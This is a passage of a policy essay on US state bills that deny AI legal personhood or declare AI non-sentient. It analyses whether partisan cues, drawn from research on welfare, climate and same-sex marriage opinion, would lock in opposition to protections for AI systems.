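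In Kentucky, the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a measure confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to escape criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). She wants people who use AI to commit crimes to remain responsible for them (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Her proposal shows that a Democrat can sponsor such a bill for reasons unrelated to religion, farming or gender.

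These votes show little about how strongly legislators feel. AI systems have no legal rights in the United States, so denying them personhood takes nothing away today. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports virtually no organized opposition to the bills. A Democrat who doubted that a bill was needed had little to gain by voting against it, and a future opponent could accuse her of wanting rights for chatbots.

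### Liability, marriage and human dignity

Supporters of the bills have three main reasons. The most common, which has no obvious connection to either party, is the fear that companies will blame their machines for harm. Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to an Oklahoma Voice article that Public Radio Tulsa republished. He imagined a company blaming a self-driving car's software for a crash. He also wanted companies to be responsible for what chatbots say to children, after hearing about minors who had harmed or killed themselves.

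Opponents of the bills share this concern but doubt that a ban would help. Courts can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, and a company remains a legal person whether or not its software is one. But if an AI system became a legal person, its makers might escape liability as shareholders can when a company fails. A ban would prevent that, but it would also keep legislators from trying Milei's idea of making AI agents pay for the damage they cause.

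Legislators can also make companies liable without settling whether AI is a person. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, describes a bill that would treat chatbots as consumer products. Their providers could be liable for an injury to a user even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill follows a model from three advocacy groups that treats chatbots as products, not people. It was introduced in October 2026 and was still in committee the next month.

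Businesses have sometimes opposed Republican bills for this reason. Moon's bill in Missouri would make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for any harm it caused and require developers to create safety mechanisms. A state Chamber of Commerce representative objected that the bill's unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and discourage investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*. Like the ranchers who opposed South Dakota's permanent ban on cultivated meat, the chamber was a group Republicans might have expected to support them.

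Moon also had to consider Trump, who had set up a task force in December 2025 to sue states over their AI laws. Moon said his bill did not go against the president's wishes. A federal lawsuit against a bill like his would put Republicans on both sides of the issue.

The second reason is to keep AI systems out of roles that belong to people. The bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would prevent AI from marrying or holding corporate office. Maynard said people were trying to marry AI companions. Reneau, one of the Tennessee sponsors, mentioned chatbots that had appeared on election ballots and companies that were exploring AI chief executives. A traditional conservative who values marriage could share these worries, and so could a progressive who does not want a company to control thousands of artificial voters.

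The third reason is to protect the special status of humans, and here the sponsors sound more like Republicans. Pody, Reneau's cosponsor, wanted to distinguish AI from "God-created life". When someone asked Claggett, the Ohio sponsor, how he could be sure AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made humans in his image. He told reporters that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak.

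Many religious Democrats could accept that argument too. Brooks's comparison with gender and Abell's attack on opponents of development are more partisan, because the parties already disagree about both subjects. These arguments were most prominent in the bills that covered nature. Liability and child safety have become more prominent in the bills about AI alone, which may help explain why those bills won more Democratic votes. But the votes were in different states and years, so the change of subject may not be the only cause.

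### Non-sentience as a matter of law

Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would deny AI systems legal personhood. They would also declare both present and future systems non-sentient, which is a claim about what the systems are rather than a decision about their legal status. The denial of personhood covers future systems too.

Legislatures often write facts into law. Rost points out that the legal definitions of death and intoxication rest on broad scientific agreement, which doesn't exist for AI consciousness. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But in a survey he cites, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25% to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. If that estimate is right, a legislature's declaration that AI is not conscious is probably true when it passes but has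 at least a one-in-four chance of becoming false within ten years.

None of the measures Rost examined has a procedure for scientific review or a sunset clause, which would make the measure expire unless legislators renewed it. Suppose that ten years from now 40% of a state's legislators think AI systems can suffer, 40% think they can't, and the rest don't want to vote on the question. The declaration would stay in force because its opponents could not find a majority to repeal it, whereas with a ten-year sunset clause it would expire because its supporters could not find a majority to renew it. The law could therefore outlast the evidence for it even if no legislator cared which party had proposed it.

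Rost suggests either a sunset clause or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies reports that scientific understanding has changed. Britain has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience. A review would require legislators to consider the science, though they might not follow it.

A declaration of non-sentience could also obstruct protections that a ban on personhood would allow. Animal cruelty laws protect dogs without making them persons. Norm Thurston, a Utah representative who supported Brooks's bill, similarly said that the state already had ways to ensure that animals were treated humanely. Utah could also forbid people to torment a sentient AI system without giving it any rights. In a state with a law like Ohio's proposal, a prosecutor would have to argue that an AI system had suffered even though the law declared it non-sentient. Legislators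 could make an exception, but only by voting that their earlier declaration was wrong or did not apply.

Rost also fears that a legal declaration could discourage research. In 1996 Congress prohibited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using certain funds to promote gun control. The law did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. This precedent applies less strongly to AI, as Rost partly concedes, because the state bills do not restrict research funding. AI companies can also study their own systems without state money.

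Courts might not strike down these laws either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025. A trial judge dismissed the case that May, ruling that the court could not decide it. Judges can't easily develop the law on AI personhood case by case if the legislature has forbidden them to recognize it.

### Companies, progressives and commentators

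Outside the legislatures, companies have given some of the clearest cues. Anthropic studies the possible welfare of its own models and calls the moral status of its Claude model "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 its researchers reported that the model contained representations resembling emotions and that these affected its behavior, but cautioned that the findings did not show whether it felt anything. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, expects society to fracture over AI and objects to research on AI welfare. Neither side of this industry dispute represents a party.

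People's views of AI companies could still turn this dispute into a partisan one. Trump's resistance to AI oversight puts him at odds with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others. Republicans who follow Trump might see concern for AI welfare as Anthropic's cause and reject it for that reason. But Democrats would not necessarily defend it, since many distrust technology companies. Critics have suggested that companies emphasize uncertainty about AI consciousness to avoid regulation, an argument that can appeal to either party.

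The best-known progressive proposal on advanced AI treats it as a danger to humans. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a federal bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new rules were in place. Sanders told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that a system smarter than humans might act outside their control. Voters who followed him on this would come to fear AI rather than sympathize with it.

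Some people concerned about AI suffering might also support a pause. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI, because programmers might create vast numbers of suffering minds. A ban on superintelligence would not fully satisfy him, since less capable systems might also suffer. But he and Sanders could support some of the same restrictions even if they disagreed about whom those restrictions protected.

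Commentators on the left and right have also dismissed the idea of machine consciousness or personhood. *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026), an essay in the Epoch Times, a conservative newspaper, defends the state bills as drawing a line that philosophy, law and common sense all require. Josh Marshall, who founded the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, gave his view in the headline of an article there, *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. Two articles are a very small sample, but they show that this skepticism exists on both sides.

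The parties are not yet giving voters opposite cues on AI personhood. Republicans have been much more active on the issue, and some call AI personhood an insult to God or part of a wider attack on tradition. The issue would become clearly partisan only if prominent Democrats defended AI personhood, or at least opposed the bans on the grounds that they might harm AI systems. The Democrats who voted against the bans in Idaho and Utah could have had other reasons, and Camuel wants a ban of her own.

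Her bill will be another small test when Kentucky's Republican-controlled legislature meets in 2027. If Republicans support it, they will join a Democrat on an issue their party has led elsewhere. If they reject it and pass a similar bill of their own, party rivalry will be a likely explanation, though that outcome would show more about who wants credit for denying AI personhood than about who wants to grant it.

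## Does a partisan label lock in opposition?

Party labels can turn people against policies they would otherwise support, but opposition is locked in only if it lasts even when the evidence or arguments change. In experiments, many people who reject a policy because of their party accept it when their party supports it, and arguments can persuade people who know that their party's leader disagrees. Republican support for same-sex marriage grew for decades while the party opposed it, but Republican support for action on climate change fell.

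### The same policy from a different party

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave liberal and conservative students a fake newspaper report about a made-up state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real American program, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, plus medical insurance, housing subsidies and college tuition. The other was harsher than any real program, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months. The report said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. The table shows how 72 students rated the plans on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

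| Students | Plan | Democrats support it | Republicans support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Generous | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberal | Harsh | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservative | Generous | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservative | Harsh | 3.00 | 4.86 |

In the experiment, party mattered far more than the content of a welfare plan. Liberals preferred a harsh Democratic plan to a generous Republican one, and the highest rating came from conservatives who thought that Republicans wanted lavish welfare.

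The students could tell the plans apart. In a second experiment, liberals who read nothing about the parties preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. In a third, conservatives who learned the parties' positions remembered about as many details as those who didn't, so they had not simply stopped reading. Students in the first experiment also said the details of the plan had contributed more to their opinion than the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican, rating them 5.71 and 3.25 out of 7.

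Cohen's samples were small, and he picked students with strong partisan views. His reports described parties that were more united than real ones usually are. They also quoted politicians' arguments, which might have persuaded some students on their own. When Cohen removed the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberals, Democratic opposition still lowered average support for the generous plan from 5.20 to 4.07, but that left it near the middle of the scale.

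Donald Trump made a larger test possible because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. Barber and Pope used his actual statements as cues in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2018). They surveyed 1,300 Americans on subjects such as guns, immigration and the minimum wage, according to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*. Some respondents read nothing about Trump. Others first read that he supported a liberal policy, such as a minimum wage above $10 an hour, or a conservative one. Many moved toward whichever position they saw. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him. So were self-described conservatives, even when he endorsed a liberal policy.

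Cues also affect opinion on climate policy, where the parties have disagreed for years. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, asked 1,056 Americans in 2014 about a plan to put a price on carbon emissions. On a scale from −3 to 3, Republicans gave the plan an average of 0.67 if Republican politicians had proposed it and −0.07 if Democrats had. Democrats gave it 1.45 if Democrats had proposed it and 0.85 if Republicans had.

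Democratic sponsorship therefore shifted the average Republican response from mildly favorable to neutral. Respondents expected much stronger opposition, guessing that the average Republican would give a Democratic plan −0.82. Van Boven and colleagues think people follow their party partly because they expect everyone else in it to do so. That may be right, but the survey measured expectations and opinions together, so people may instead have assumed that others in their party agreed with them.

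These experiments show that opinions depend on what a party currently says, and none of them demonstrates lock-in. If a party changed its position on AI sentience, many of its voters would probably change theirs. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (Nemčok, Wass and Vesa) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where Finnish voters moved toward welfare reforms that their preferred parties had introduced.

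But a politician who tries to change the party's position may lose office before persuading its voters. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, dismissed climate change in the 1990s because Al Gore was worried about it. He later accepted the science and proposed a carbon tax offset by cuts to other taxes. He lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin, though he had also offended conservatives in other ways.

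Researchers also know little about how long the effect of a single party cue lasts, despite having run perhaps hundreds of cue experiments, according to Tappin and Hewitt's *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (2021). In an earlier study of newspaper opinion pieces, about half of the initial change in attitudes remained up to a month later. Tappin and Hewitt suggest that the influence of cues might fade faster, because people may give them less thought. Outside experiments, however, voters hear the same cue repeatedly.

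### Arguments against a leader's position

If party identity locks in opposition, people should dismiss an argument when they know that their leader rejects it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), using 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Biden. Respondents read their leader's position, a message against it, both, or neither. One message to Trump voters cited a Senate report that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of those voters also learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding.

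Learning the leader's position influenced people, but the messages were about as persuasive whether or not people knew that position. Rand and Tappin conclude in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy) that partisans treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they held up under further checks.

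If party cues and arguments work separately, new evidence can raise support in both parties without closing the gap between them. Suppose half of each party supports a rule against causing AI systems needless distress. One party's leader attacks the rule, and support among that party's voters drops by 10 points. New research then raises support by 6 points in both parties, leaving it at 46% in the leader's party and 56% in the other. A pollster who saw only the 10-point gap might conclude that opposition was locked in, even though the research raised support equally in both parties.

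Real partisans will not always read the research, though. They can avoid arguments they dislike, and friendly commentators will supply them with replies.

Party cues also have less influence when people can judge a policy for themselves. In *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, Chong and Mullinix (2019) found that people relied on cues less when a policy was plainly liberal or conservative. In an article for LSE (2019), they describe how Democrats choosing between a sales tax and an income tax would support whichever one their party did, until they learned that a sales tax takes a larger share of income from the poor. A rule on AI distress is not plainly liberal or conservative, so many voters would look to their party.

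People may rely less on a partisan label when they know more about the policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while making people think harder did not. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) adds that the effect varied by issue, and that some people may have used the information to work out what their own group would want.

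Prior knowledge seems to work differently. Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018), in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, ran a version of the climate experiment with 1,178 people. The party cue still influenced people who knew about the policy, and those who knew more were more polarized. One likely reason is that people who have followed a long political dispute have also learned which side their party is on. Few people have learned that about AI sentience, so they could still receive information about it before they receive a party cue.

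People may be less likely to follow their party on issues they care a lot about. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* concludes that people tend to follow their party's leader, but that the extent depends on how important the issue is to them. Chong and Mullinix note that party cues had little effect on attitudes to abortion, an issue over which some voters changed their party rather than their view. People devoted to an AI companion might also switch parties.

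### Climate change and same-sex marriage

Experiments last minutes, so surveys repeated over decades better show whether opposition lasts. Gallup has long asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun and whether the law should recognize same-sex marriages. The table shows the share who said yes, with the climate figures rounded.

| Issue | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
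|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming has begun | Late 1990s | about 50% | about 50% | close to 0 |
| | 2008 | about 75% | about 40% | about 35 points |
| | 2021 | about 80% | about 30% | about 50 points |
| Recognize same-sex marriage | 1996 | 33% | 16% | 17 points |
| | 2015 | 76% | 37% | 39 points |
| | 2021 | 83% | 55% | 28 points |
| | 2025 | 88% | 41% | 47 points |

In the last row for each issue, the gap is close to 50 points. But Republicans had become much less likely to say that global warming had begun, and much more likely to support same-sex marriage. In 2025 they were more likely to support it than Democrats had been in 1996.

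Republicans changed their minds about same-sex marriage even though their leaders opposed it. In 2004 President Bush called for a constitutional amendment to ban it, and voters in 11 states approved state bans that November. In 2021, most Republicans wanted the law to recognize same-sex marriages.

Ordinary voters changed their minds about same-sex marriage before Democratic leaders did. President Clinton signed a law in 1996 that denied same-sex couples federal recognition, and President Obama did not endorse same-sex marriage until 2012, when about half the public already supported it. Carmines and Stimson found the reverse on race, where party leaders moved before voters.

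Republican support for same-sex marriage fell 14 points between 2021 and 2025. Some Republicans may have come to connect it with newer disputes over transgender rights, but the survey can't show whether they did. Either way, a party's voters can turn against a cause again after most of them have accepted it.

Climate change fits the lock-in argument better, since Republicans became more doubtful while the scientific evidence grew stronger. But asking whether the effects of climate change have begun exaggerates their doubt, because someone can accept that the climate is changing and still doubt that the effects have begun. Van Boven and colleagues instead asked people whether they agreed with four statements, including that the climate was changing and that humans were largely responsible. By that measure, 70% of Republicans believed in climate change in 2014 and 63% in 2016.

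Republican politicians were more rigid than Republican voters. Inglis described speaking about the climate to fellow Republicans in Utah, where nobody asked a question because a "loudmouth" might attack anyone who did. Afterward, people told him privately that they agreed something had to be done.

### What digital sentience shares with each

Digital sentience resembles each of these issues in some ways. The table compares the three on features that may explain why Republicans moved in opposite directions.

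| Feature | Climate change | Same-sex marriage | Digital sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | Distant, gradual harm | Gay relatives and friends in both parties | AI companions, for people who want them |
| Cost of acting | High for some industries and regions | Low | Low for limits on cruelty, very high for ending ownership |
| Main organized opponents | Fossil fuel companies | Religious groups | Possibly AI companies and religious groups |
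| Factual dispute | Scientists broadly agree | Few facts in dispute | No agreed test |

Personal contact probably did much to increase support for same-sex marriage. In 2013, Pew found that 14% of Americans had changed their minds in its favor, and about a third of them said it was because they knew someone gay. That year Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, announced his support after his son had come out to him. Conservative parents have gay children too, so people who would never have sought this contact had it anyway.

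AI companions may not have the same effect. People choose to use them, and those who find the idea ridiculous may never talk to one for long. Portman also had no doubt that his son had feelings, whereas someone who loves an AI companion may still think of it as a product, as most people did with Emma, the imaginary AI colleague.

The financial incentives look more like those in the climate dispute than those in the dispute over same-sex marriage. Fossil fuel companies had much to lose from limits on emissions. Van Boven and colleagues cite research finding that ExxonMobil acknowledged the risks of climate change in internal documents while encouraging doubt in newspaper advertisements. Same-sex marriage threatened no large industry, and 379 companies and business groups supported it before the Supreme Court in 2015. AI companies could lose a lot of money if they no longer owned their systems,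 but they could probably afford a rule against tormenting those systems for fun.

Once some states had recognized same-sex marriages, people elsewhere could also see that their own marriages were unaffected. A state that protected AI systems could show that prices had barely risen, but showing that any AI system was better off would be much harder.

We can't tell from two histories which of these features mattered most, and anyone who picks the histories already knows their outcomes. But if cost and organized opposition mattered, opposition to limits on cruelty should be easier to weaken than opposition to AI personhood.

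### When capture helps a cause

A cause does not always lose support when it becomes part of the culture war. Suppose 90% of one party's voters and 10% of the other's support a measure. In a state where the first party has 60% of voters and the second has 40%, total support is 58%, with 54 points from the first party and 4 from the second. The table compares this with a nonpartisan measure that 40% of each party's voters support.

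| First party's share of voters | Support if the parties split 90% to 10% | Support if both are at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 42% | 40% |

The partisan measure is more popular in all three states than the measure neither party has claimed, and it has the only majority, in one state. If 60% of both parties had supported the unclaimed measure, it would have had a majority in every state, and moving from there to a 90-to-10 split between the parties would have been a serious loss.

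So capture is most dangerous for causes that are already popular. About 90% of Americans think pigs should have room to turn around, and advocates for pigs have little to gain from making this a Democratic opinion. Only 11% of each party's voters told The Center Square that advanced AI should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. If that rose to 60% in one party and fell to zero in the other, and the parties were the same size, overall support would still be only 30%. But a majority of one party would be in favor, which might be enough to get AI rights into its platform.

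Gains won through one party tend to stay in the places it controls, and they can disappear when it loses power. Obama pledged to cut American emissions under the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. If two parties alternated in power every four years and only one protected AI systems, those systems would be protected half the time. That is better than nothing for a system that can suffer, but developers might not redesign their products for a rule they expected to be repealed after the next election.

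State protections could be easier to avoid for AI than for animals, because a company can move its software to another state's data center much more easily than a farmer can move a herd of pigs. States could instead regulate the AI services sold to their residents, as California does with pork, but AI companies would then have the same reason as the pork industry to ask Congress to override those laws.

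### Ways to avoid capture

People who want to keep a cause from becoming partisan often recommend finding messengers from the other side. The best evidence comes from a vaccination campaign that used Trump. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports a trial in which researchers spent $100,000 in October 2021 on YouTube advertisements, which were 27-second compilations of Trump's comments on Fox News about the COVID-19 vaccine. Counties that received them recorded an average of 103 more vaccinations, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, which would put the cost at about a dollar per additional vaccination. But even if the advertisements had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favorable almost 10% of the time.

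Trump's supporters already trusted him, and praising the vaccine did not end his career. Less powerful politicians risk losing office, as Inglis did. Supporters of AI protections would also have to find a prominent conservative who sincerely agreed with them.

Advocates can also change their arguments. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this in 2013 with messages about the environment. Most such messages focus on harm and care, which appeal more to liberals. When Feinberg and Willer instead described pollution as contaminating something pure, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared. In 2015 they found that conservatives were more favorable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans.

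Those experiments measured people's immediate reaction to a text that no politician had attacked. Conservative morality could also count against AI, as it did when sponsors of the state personhood bills used religious arguments. Appealing to parents who don't want their children to practice cruelty may be safer.

Neutral language might also help. The Association for Psychological Science's *Republicans and Democrats Generally Agree on Climate Change* reports Van Boven and colleagues' suggestion that replacing politically loaded words could separate climate policy from identity. "Needless distress" is less loaded than "AI rights" and implies a smaller demand. But opponents can choose their own words, and they will probably say "robot rights".

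In an experiment reported in *Does informing partisans about partisan bias reduce partisan bias?*, Ferrari (2024) found that warning people about the bias reduced the effect of one party cue by 13.8 points among Republicans and 6 points among Democrats. But it would be hard to give millions of voters that warning just before they heard a politician speak.

Technical standards can be set without public support. Engineers or regulators could agree on how to test AI systems for signs of distress, and companies can act without any law. Anthropic, for example, lets some of its Claude models end abusive conversations. Few voters would notice such a measure, so politicians would have little reason to attack it.

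But a standard can become controversial when people notice its effects. In 2007 President Bush signed a law with efficiency requirements that ordinary incandescent light bulbs could not meet. Fred Upton, a Republican congressman, had helped write that part of the law. Four years later conservatives were calling the requirements a ban on light bulbs, and Upton supported repealing them. The House voted 233 to 193 for repeal, short of the two-thirds required under the procedure its leaders had chosen. Manufacturers had already begun to change their products, which gave the standard some protection that a promise to regulate later would not have had.

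Delay is the hardest remedy to test. It might give researchers time to learn more about AI sentience, and people time to get used to AI companions, before a party takes a side. If advocates had waited longer to demand same-sex marriage, some states might not have written bans into their constitutions in 2004. But those early demands also made people discuss the question, and public support later grew.

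The opinion cascade experiments suggest that waiting is risky, because the first people to answer strongly influenced which side each party took. If supporters of AI protections keep quiet, the first to take a public position may all be opponents. Advocates could instead put off demands for personhood but still oppose the state bills that would declare AI systems non-sentient, or ask for sunset clauses in them.

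### The need for political support

Advocates who avoid partisan conflict may find that no politician has a reason to help them. Farm animal welfare already has this problem, even though it is popular with both parties' voters. When one party adopts a cause, as Democrats have adopted abortion rights, the cause gains politicians who will introduce its bills and who would lose something by abandoning it.

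This is a strong objection to relying only on neutral language and technical standards. A company can drop a voluntary standard when it becomes expensive, and voters who never heard of it won't complain. AI systems can't vote, so they depend on people to notice when a company does this.

A cause associated with one party can still win votes from the other. In December 2022 Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act, which requires the federal government to recognize same-sex marriages. Democrats led the effort, but 39 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate voted for it, and Senate Democrats could not have overcome a filibuster without Republican votes. Most Republicans in both chambers voted no. By then a large national majority supported same-sex marriage, and hundreds of thousands of same-sex couples were already married. Protections for AI systems have no comparable constituency,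 so a party that championed them now might wait a long time for similar support from the other party.
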